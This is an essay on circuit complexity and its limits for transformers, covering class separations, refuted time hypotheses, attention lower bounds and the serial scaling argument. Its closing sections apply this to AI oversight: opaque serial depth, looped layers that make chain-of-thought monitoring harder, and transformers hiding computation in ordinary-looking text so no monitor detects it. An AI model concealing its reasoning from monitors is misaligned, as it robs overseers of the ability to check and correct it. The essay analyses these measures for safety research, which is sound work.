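In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist and co-writer of the blog Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling, and wrote around 2024 that it did not apply to three other popular conjectures, all of which were disproved in October 2026.

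The class separations in the table do have this second kind of support, from P-complete problems and from the S5 word problem. But NC1 is a much smaller class than P, so constant-depth circuits for everything in NC1 would be less surprising than a fast parallel method for everything in P. Constant-depth circuits have also turned out to be more powerful than they looked, as the TC0 circuits for division show. I therefore think TC0 ≠ NC1 is more likely to be false than NC ≠ P.

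Raz and McKenzie proved in 1999 that NC and P differ if circuits may not use NOT gates. But such results don't always hold for ordinary circuits. Razborov showed in 1985 that deciding whether a graph has a perfect matching requires circuits of more than polynomial size if they have no NOT gates, yet ordinary circuits of polynomial size can do it.

Neighbouring classes sometimes turn out to be equal. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that random choices don't help machines with logarithmic memory. Most researchers had expected this, and it doesn't change what is known about how TC0, NC1, L, NL and P relate to each other. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so the absence of a class separation from the catalogue means little.

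### Why separations are hard to prove

A modest-looking bound would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Suppose that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve the S5 word problem using n¹⁰ wires. Cut the sequence into blocks of length m = n^(1/90), and use a small copy of the circuit, with m¹⁰ wires, to combine each block into one rearrangement. Then do the same with the results. After 90 rounds one rearrangement is left. The rounds use at most about 2n/m blocks altogether, so the total is about

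(2n/m) · m¹⁰ = 2n · m⁹ = 2n^1.1

The depth is 90 times as large but still constant. Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that the same method works for any polynomial and any exponent above 1. Proving that the S5 word problem needs n^1.2 wires at every constant depth would therefore show that the problem is outside TC0. Known bounds for parity come close, but their exponent approaches 1 as the permitted depth grows.

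The natural-proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich described in 1994, explains why the methods that worked for AC0 do not extend further. Any AC0 function can be made constant by fixing some of its n input bits while leaving some fixed power of n free. Parity and almost all random functions lack this property. A program can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, so it provides an efficient test that distinguishes AC0 functions from random ones.

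For TC0, cryptography suggests that no such test exists. Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute. If problems such as factoring are hard enough, no efficient test can tell these functions from truly random ones. Later constructions rely on lattice problems instead. If any of these constructions is secure, a proof that separates TC0 from a larger class must use a property that is rare among random functions or hard to check. A sufficiently fast attack on all the constructions would remove this barrier.

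Diagonalisation avoids the natural proofs barrier because it doesn't rely on properties of random functions. It builds a problem whose answers differ somewhere from those of every machine on a list. Allender's proof that uniform TC0 can't compute the permanent uses this method, but it doesn't establish a lower bound for problems as easy as those in NC1 or P.

The conjecture about cycles is hard to prove for the same reason. Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang showed in 2018 that a proof that some problem in P needs more than a constant number of cluster rounds would also separate NC1 from P.

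### Looking something up twice

Communication arguments prove limits without any conjecture, because they count bits instead of comparing complexity classes. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) used one in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* to show that a single layer can't compose two large functions. The input lists a function f on n items, then a function g, then an item x, and the model must output g(f(x)). If f gives each person's father and g each person's mother, the answer is the paternal grandmother of x.

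In one layer, the tokens for g affect the answer only through the last position's attention. Each head returns a weighted average, and g's tokens contribute d numbers to its numerator and one to its denominator, where d is the length of a value vector. With H heads and p bits per number, the last position therefore receives at most H(d + 1)p bits about g.

These bits depend on x and g but not on f, because tokens in the first layer have not yet read one another. If the model is always right, then changing f while keeping the same bits reveals g's value at any item one likes. The bits must therefore determine the whole of g. There are nⁿ possible functions, so

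H(d + 1)p ≥ n log n

For a layer with 96 heads, value vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is 198,144, so the layer must fail for some functions once n exceeds about 14,400. Adding a second layer removes this limit, because the first layer can fetch f(x) and the second can use it to look up g(f(x)). Peng and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model needs a chain of thought of at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) tokens to compute longer compositions.

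The argument doesn't carry over directly to deeper models, because after the first layer the vectors at g's tokens may already contain information about f. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) overcomes this obstacle for decoders, proving that an L-layer decoder can compose L functions in sequence only if Hdp grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. With one more layer, a small decoder can do the task easily.

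The proof treats each function as the private information of one player. Each layer is a round in which players send short messages, which masking restricts to players later in the input. The proof keeps a large set of inputs that have produced the same messages so far. This set shrinks in every round, but after L rounds it still contains inputs with different answers.

The theorem was the first unconditional limit on softmax decoders of any fixed depth, but it barely constrains models of realistic size. The exponent on n shrinks as the depth L grows. Even if the exponent were 1/16, the theorem would not rule out a model with Hdp of about 200,000 until the input reached about 10⁸⁵ tokens.

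The proof does not apply to encoders, because information in them can flow in both directions. They can compose the functions in pairs, using a number of layers proportional to log L. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, lower bounds for encoders would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates. The output of such a gate depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, as with majority and parity. An unmasked layer can compute something similar, because attention can find the share of 1s and the feed-forward step can apply a function to it. A task too hard for every small encoder would therefore be too hard for the corresponding circuits.

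Proving that would be a breakthrough. The usual method of fixing randomly chosen inputs doesn't simplify symmetric gates. For example, a parity gate with half its inputs fixed still computes the parity of the other half, possibly negated.

The limits on unique hard attention and the gain from padding at constant precision do not depend on unproved conjectures either, but both results concern weaker models.

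### The refutations of October 2026

The conjectures that fell in October concern exact running times. A k-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most k variables or negated variables. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that deciding whether a 3-SAT formula with n variables can be true takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Its strong form (SETH) held that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), so for large k almost no improvement on trying all 2ⁿ assignments is possible.

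OpenAI, and soon afterwards Anthropic, refuted both. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. If the hidden constant is 1, a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables still has an exponent of about 0.66n. This is far from polynomial time, so P ≠ NP is unaffected, and the algorithm has no bearing on the separations inside P.

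The other two conjectures were refuted by even smaller margins. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds three numbers adding up to zero among n integers in time O(n^1.9992). The conjecture had been that no algorithm could do much better than n². For a billion integers, the new algorithm saves less than 2% of the time, ignoring constant factors. The same method finds all shortest paths in a graph in time O(n^2.9995) instead of n³.

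*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990 that rules out algorithms for satisfiability that run in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L. Many lower bounds based on ETH still follow from this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. But it can't replace SETH, because it doesn't distinguish running times of 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2), and the bounds on attention depend on that difference.

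### How fast attention can be

Standard attention compares all pairs of tokens, which takes time proportional to n². For vectors whose length is proportional to log n, *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that an algorithm can approximate the result in almost linear time if all entries of the queries, keys and values stay well below √(log n). If the entries may reach a constant multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can do this in time n^(2−ε) if SETH is true.

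In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) applied the idea to whole models. A transformer can find the most similar pair among many documents. Under the same kind of assumption, this task takes roughly quadratic time, so no model that runs in truly subquadratic time, including Mamba, can do it.

Both results depend on SETH through the orthogonal-vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that this takes about n² time, even if the vectors' length is only a large multiple of log n.

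Attention can solve the problem directly. The first list supplies the queries and the second the keys, and each score is −2 ln n times the number of places where both vectors have a 1. An orthogonal pair has score 0 and therefore weight 1 before normalisation, while every other pair has weight at most 1/n². One extra key always has score −ln n, and therefore weight 1/n. Its value is 1, and all other keys have value 0. If a query has an orthogonal partner, its output is below 1/n. If it has none, the other weights add up to at most 1/n, so the output is at least 1/2. A fast algorithm for attention, even an approximate one, would therefore solve orthogonal vectors fast. Alman and Song's reduction is more elaborate because it works with smaller entries.

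SETH supports the orthogonal vectors conjecture through a reduction from satisfiability. For a formula with 40 variables, the reduction lists all 2²⁰ assignments to the first 20 variables and all 2²⁰ assignments to the other 20. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if the half-assignment leaves that clause unsatisfied and 0 otherwise. Two vectors, one from each list, are orthogonal exactly when their half-assignments together satisfy every clause. For a formula with n variables, each list has length N = 2^(n/2), so an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in time N^(2−ε) would solve satisfiability in time 2^((1−ε/2)n), which SETH rules out.

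The reduction goes only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability doesn't give one for orthogonal vectors. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open. For vectors of length c log n, the best known algorithm takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)), which approaches n² as c grows. The attention bounds have lost their main support, but nobody has shown that they are wrong.

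Brunner and colleagues note that the October algorithms don't refute the version of SETH in which clauses may have any length. The reduction above also works for these formulas, so this version still implies that orthogonal vectors is hard when the vectors may be long. SETH gave the stronger result for short vectors because formulas with short clauses can be reduced to formulas with few clauses, and no suitable method is known for formulas with long clauses. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to close this gap with a new hypothesis about clauses of logarithmic length.

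Chukhin also proves the conjecture unconditionally for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. These circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the orthogonal vectors problem when the vectors have polylogarithmic length. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that count or multiply matrices, as one would expect a fast attention algorithm to do.

If the vectors have a fixed length d, faster attention is possible whatever the size of the entries. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time about n^(2−2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. This is almost linear for d = 2 or 3, but the exponent is 1.94 for d = 64, a realistic length for one head's queries and keys. At a million tokens, the algorithm would be about 2.3 times faster, but the hidden factors, which depend on d, would probably cancel that saving. Huang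 and Chen also show that if the orthogonal-vectors conjecture is true, truly subquadratic attention is impossible once d grows with n, however slowly.

### The lower bounds of November 2026

In November, AI systems proved lower bounds that researchers had sought for decades. The best known separates VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants with addition and multiplication gates. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that small circuits of this kind can compute, including the determinant, and the permanent is complete for VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's result that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size

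2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

If the hidden constant is 1, this bound overtakes n¹⁰ once log n exceeds 1,000. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound the same day. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end in a diagonalisation, which is presumably how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier.

The theorem doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits, because these can work on the individual bits of a number, while algebraic circuits can only add and multiply. The corresponding Boolean statement is that circuits of polynomial size and depth (log n)² can't compute the permanent. Even if proved, it would not separate NC from P. Allender's theorem already ruled out computing the permanent with a transformer that answers in one pass. Whether a transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can compute it remains open.

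A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The same paper contains a lower bound for element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the numbers in a list are different. Until then, the best lower bounds for explicit functions on general circuits with two-input gates were linear. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) lists them as 3.1n and, from a recent preprint, 3.5n.

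Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) works out the consequence for Boolean circuits in a computer-checked proof. For a list of 2ʷ numbers with 2w bits each, or N bits in total, a circuit needs more than

(N · w^η − 3N) / 4

gates for some constant η > 0 and all large enough w. Because w is roughly log N, this grows faster than any multiple of N. The proof doesn't supply a value for η. If it were 0.1, the new bound would overtake 3.5N only when w passed two trillion.

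All the classes from AC0 to P allow circuits of any polynomial size, so a lower bound slightly above linear can't show that a problem is outside any of them. Element distinctness is in AC0 because a circuit can compare all pairs of numbers at once. Go Check Yourself constructs such a circuit with at most 4N² gates. Matrix multiplication is in TC0, however many operations it takes in total, because each entry of the product is a sum of products.

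A bound on size alone also couldn't separate TC0 from NC1 by way of the S5 word problem, because the tree of rounds solves that problem with n − 1 constant-size circuits, for a linear total size. If the problem is hard for transformers, it is because they have to finish in constant depth, and the November results don't limit depth.

Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof within his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects one before long. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no transformer can decide satisfiability for formulas of every length, even with a polynomial chain of thought. It would not settle whether TC0 ≠ NC1 or NC ≠ P.

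## Arguing from NC versus P to what a model can do efficiently

If NC and P differ, some problems in P do not parallelise well. Some researchers draw a practical conclusion from this: for certain useful tasks, a larger model is no substitute for a model that takes more steps. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training on vast amounts of text is affordable only if the architecture processes many tokens at once.
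2. Such an architecture leaves room for few dependent steps, so it can solve only problems in a low class such as TC0.
3. If NC and P differ, P-complete problems lie outside every class of this kind.
4. A wider model stays in the same class, so these problems need more sequential steps, and extra width can't replace them.

Merrill and Sabharwal call the tension between the first two steps the parallelism tradeoff. They proved the second step for log-precision transformers and described its extension to every equally parallel architecture as speculative. The tradeoff has since turned out not to be rigid, because linear RNNs such as DeltaNet go beyond TC0 with only slightly deeper circuits. But they too stay well inside NC.

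One of Merrill and Sabharwal's P-complete examples is Horn satisfiability, which amounts to drawing conclusions from facts and rules. Suppose the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B imply C", "A and C imply D" and "B and D imply E". A solver can test all the rules at once, but it still needs three rounds to derive E, because each rule after the first uses the previous rule's conclusion. If every rule had a single premise, the problem would be the same as finding a path in a directed graph. The solver could then merge rules in pairs, doubling the number of steps each rule covers, and finish in about log n rounds. This doesn't work as well when rules have two premises. Merging the first two rules above gives "A and B imply D", but in general a merged rule has more premises than either of its parts, and the number of possible merged rules grows exponentially.

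### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, turn the argument into a claim about progress in machine learning. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the union of TC0, TC1 and so on, which is the same class as NC. Their hypothesis is that many important tasks are inherently serial, so that progress on them requires more serial computation and not only more parallel computation. They name four kinds of task, but each also has versions with a shortcut:

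| Task | Why it can be serial | A version with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by one local rule | Rule 110 can carry out any computation | Rule 90, described below |
| Predicting the motion of many bodies | Colliding billiard balls can act as logic gates | Balls that never collide |
| Choosing actions in sequence | In some environments, even a nearly optimal choice requires solving a serial problem | Choices that affect only the next reward |
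| Answering mathematical questions | A list of calculations can encode a circuit | Calculations that use each intermediate result only once |

Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if the cell and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Predicting it is P-complete. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After 1,024 updates, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so those updates can be computed in a single jump, even though the rule looks just as sequential as Rule 110. The same shortcut works for any power of two, so 1,000 updates take six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.

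A sequential method is weak evidence that a problem has no parallel one. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a chain of simple steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, is probably inherently serial. The S5 word problem fits that description but is in NC1. A claim that a problem is inherently serial needs a reduction from a P-complete problem.

Their experimental evidence is also less direct than the theory. Aggarwal and Welleck found that language models scored higher on four mathematics benchmarks with one long chain of thought than with a majority vote over several shorter ones, for the same number of tokens. But voting is a poor use of parallel computation, since every attempt repeats much the same work. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 4,096. Both networks have a fixed depth, so no complexity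 class separates them, and the deeper one may have been easier to train.

Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models can stay in TC0 despite their many steps. Their model refines an output of fixed size, and its error after T steps shrinks at least as fast as d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. A fixed number of steps therefore achieves any required accuracy, and a fixed number of TC0 passes is still in TC0. The theorem doesn't apply if the output's complexity grows with the size of the problem, or if the network has learned something other than the standard denoising task. It therefore doesn't contradict Svete and Sabharwal's result that diffusion models can compute more when their answers can grow and they can freely choose what to overwrite.

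### Worst cases and the meaning of "serial"

A problem is P-complete because of its hardest instances. A knowledge base with a million Horn rules may contain no deduction more than 12 steps deep, so 12 parallel rounds would be enough to answer every question about it. Liu and colleagues accept this, and add that an approximate answer from a parallel method may be good enough. Their theorem about sequential decisions rules out good enough approximations only for environments they construct for the purpose.

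Parallel work can greatly speed up some P-complete problems, even in the worst case. Suppose every description of a circuit with m gates must also list about m² gates that do nothing. Evaluating such circuits is still P-complete, because adding useless gates is easy. But the input length n is now roughly m², and evaluating the circuit level by level takes at most m rounds, or about √n. For an input of length one million, that is about 1,000 rounds.

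If NC ≠ P, no algorithm with polynomially many processors solves a P-complete problem in polylogarithmic time. But for an input of length one million, (log₂ n)³ is about 8,000, so an algorithm that runs in polylogarithmic time could be slower than one that doesn't. The distinction between NC and P is a reliable guide to speed only for much longer inputs.

A problem in NC may also be impractical to solve in parallel. On a map with 1,000 points and 5,000 one-way arrows, an ordinary search can find out whether a path joins two points in about 6,000 steps. Repeated squaring needs only ten rounds, but each round checks a billion triples of points. That is more than a million times as much work, and it can save little time because the ordinary search is already fast.

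### What forty layers can cover

The theorems about fixed depth concern unbounded inputs, so their practical force depends on how fast the required depth grows. If a model needs two layers to combine neighbouring results, each pair of layers doubles the length it can handle. Forty layers then give 20 doublings, enough for

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps

Listed at one token per step, that many steps would fill a context window of about a million tokens. Other methods give very different limits for a model of the same depth:

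| Method | Layers needed | Limit with 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one layer per doubling | log n | About 1.1 trillion items |
| Tree with two layers per doubling | 2 log n | About a million items |
| Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages, with separate weights in each layer | 4 log n + 5 | 256 items |
| Trend in models trained to combine rearrangements | 4.8 log n − 15.8 | About 3,200 items |
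| Evaluating an arbitrary circuit level by level | 2 per level | 20 levels |

The trend comes from models trained on at most 1,024 items, so the fourth limit is an extrapolation.

Fixed depth need not matter much for the S5 word problem, even though the problem is probably outside TC0. For a P-complete problem it can matter even on shallow instances, because nobody knows a general way to double the number of levels that a layer covers. A circuit with 21 levels is already too deep for the obvious 40-layer method. The case for more serial steps is therefore much stronger for P-complete tasks than for ordinary state tracking, and it depends on the instances' depth rather than their length.

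Extra width helps a little. A lookup table can replace several levels of two-input gates, but a result four levels up may depend on 16 bits, which takes a table of 65,536 entries. Each further level squares the size of the table, to about 4 billion entries for five levels and 2 × 10¹⁹ for six. This supports the fourth step of the argument at realistic sizes, although a particular circuit may have a shortcut that is smaller than a table.

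Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the link between worst-case theorems and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. Failures of learning weaken that link further, because a model may fail long before it reaches the depth limit.

### Hardware and physical limits

In NC, signals travel instantly between any two gates. *Circuit Complexity From Physical Constraints* (Prada and Mali, 2025) instead models a machine in three-dimensional space, where a signal can travel only a distance proportional to the time t. The machine therefore has room for at most about t³ gates, and data can enter through its surface at a rate of at most about t². Reading n tokens takes at least about √n units of time, and a machine running for that long has room for about n^1.5 gates. Standard attention compares n² pairs, so its running time must grow like n^(2/3). For a million tokens, ignoring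 constant factors, that is 10,000 units of time, compared with 1,000 to read the input.

Prada and Mali conclude that attention cannot scale at the ideal rate. Their calculation holds for the usual way of computing attention, but the general claim requires a proof that no circuit with about n^1.5 gates can compute attention. Nobody has proved a lower bound close to n^1.5 for general circuits on any problem in P. The paper cites a quadratic lower bound for attention by Keles and colleagues, but that bound assumed SETH, which was disproved in October 2026.

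A later version of the work, *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, applies the same reasoning to NC. In three dimensions, even computing parity takes time at least proportional to √n, because the input has to cross the machine's surface. If the bits are already spread through the machine's volume, the distance between them still grows like n^(1/3), which outgrows any power of log n. Polylogarithmic time is therefore impossible for very long inputs, whether or not NC equals P. But light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so at current sizes the constant factors matter more than these exponents.

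Today's hardware is a more immediate limit on serial computation. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the Serial Scaling Hypothesis to data such as step-by-step code repairs, and reports that its recurrent training is close to a worst case for current chips because it consists of small operations that must wait for one another and for memory. This supports the first step of the argument, but only as a point about efficiency in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore want faster sequential processors as well as more parallel ones.

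### Research mathematics

The TC0 bound covers a single pass through the network, so it doesn't conflict with AI systems having settled open problems in October and November 2026. Systems that solve research mathematics write long chains of thought and use tools such as proof checkers and program interpreters. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish an architecture from a model, meaning the architecture plus its inference procedure. Tools extend that procedure, since a program the model calls can run billions of sequential steps outside the network.

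The first step of the argument is weakest here, because parallel training on text doesn't force the trained model to reason in parallel. A transformer can train on a finished chain of thought in parallel, since every token is already there, and then generate new chains one token at a time. Reinforcement learning loses part of the advantage of parallel training, because the model has to generate its own chains during training.

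Complexity classes describe worst-case difficulty over all inputs, so they don't limit a model's ability to prove any particular theorem. For example, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete in standard formal systems. If P ≠ NP, no model with a polynomial chain of thought can do this for every statement, but it may still succeed on a given conjecture. Liu and colleagues note that for problems beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of work, not the need to do it serially. Parallel attempts can then be very useful, particularly when a proof checker can identify one that succeeded.

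### Opaque serial depth

The same argument applies to the oversight of AI systems. A standard transformer can pass information from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. If a dangerous plan requires more sequential reasoning than one forward pass allows, part of that reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought, where people or other models can read it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything readable. They draw the computation as a circuit, mark the readable points, such as written tokens, and take the longest path between them. Operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers count as one step, so a sum of n numbers takes about log n steps. They define depth by the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes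 the same function, so that an inefficient implementation doesn't inflate the result. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but any valid circuit gives an upper limit. At the longest context, this limit is 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give stricter rules for what counts as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them from human-readable material, has gained no new kind of output since, and has not been retrained to use them as a code for hidden vectors. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, their measure is about

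L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

They allow different elementary operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. For a model with 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 6,880. Changes to the design have very unequal effects:

| Design | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6,880 |
| Context twice as long | 6,960 |
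| Vectors twice as long | 7,200 |
| All layers applied twice | 13,760 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps that pass on hidden vectors instead of tokens | 6,880,000 |

Making a transformer wider hardly increases how much serial reasoning it can do silently, but looping its layers increases this in proportion to the number of loops. Padded models with polylogarithmically many loops can solve every problem in NC, as Svete and colleagues confirm for a range of designs. A model that feeds its hidden vectors back into itself doesn't need to write out its reasoning at all. If a model can read and rewrite an opaque memory between conversations, the depth of its silent reasoning has no fixed limit. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and calculate that doubling the depth by looping would match years of ordinary scaling.

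Mamba normally processes one token at a time, but its opaque depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's, because that measure depends on the function being computed rather than how the software runs it.

### Looped layers in a deployed model

The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looped layers, in its model Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

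OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Astra's chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Greater depth may be part of the reason, but the public evidence is inconclusive, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

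### From written steps to readable ones

Opaque depth limits what a model can compute without visible reasoning, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of reasoning exceeds that limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that planning in uncertain environments is P-complete, so a shallow model should struggle to do much of it in one pass. But a short plan in a simple environment may need very little depth, and a calculation that takes people a million steps may have a shallow equivalent, like the tree that fits into 40 layers. Thousands of elementary operations may also be enough for reasoning that an overseer would want to see.

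The result can also depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, passes both tokens and hidden vectors between its steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a depth limit 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those vectors are opaque, but only 1.1 times if people can interpret them.

Written steps also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it, and that heavy training for correct answers could make chains of thought less understandable. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave such changes out of their measure so that developers can calculate it before training. A model whose reasoning has become gibberish therefore keeps the same low depth as one whose reasoning is clear.
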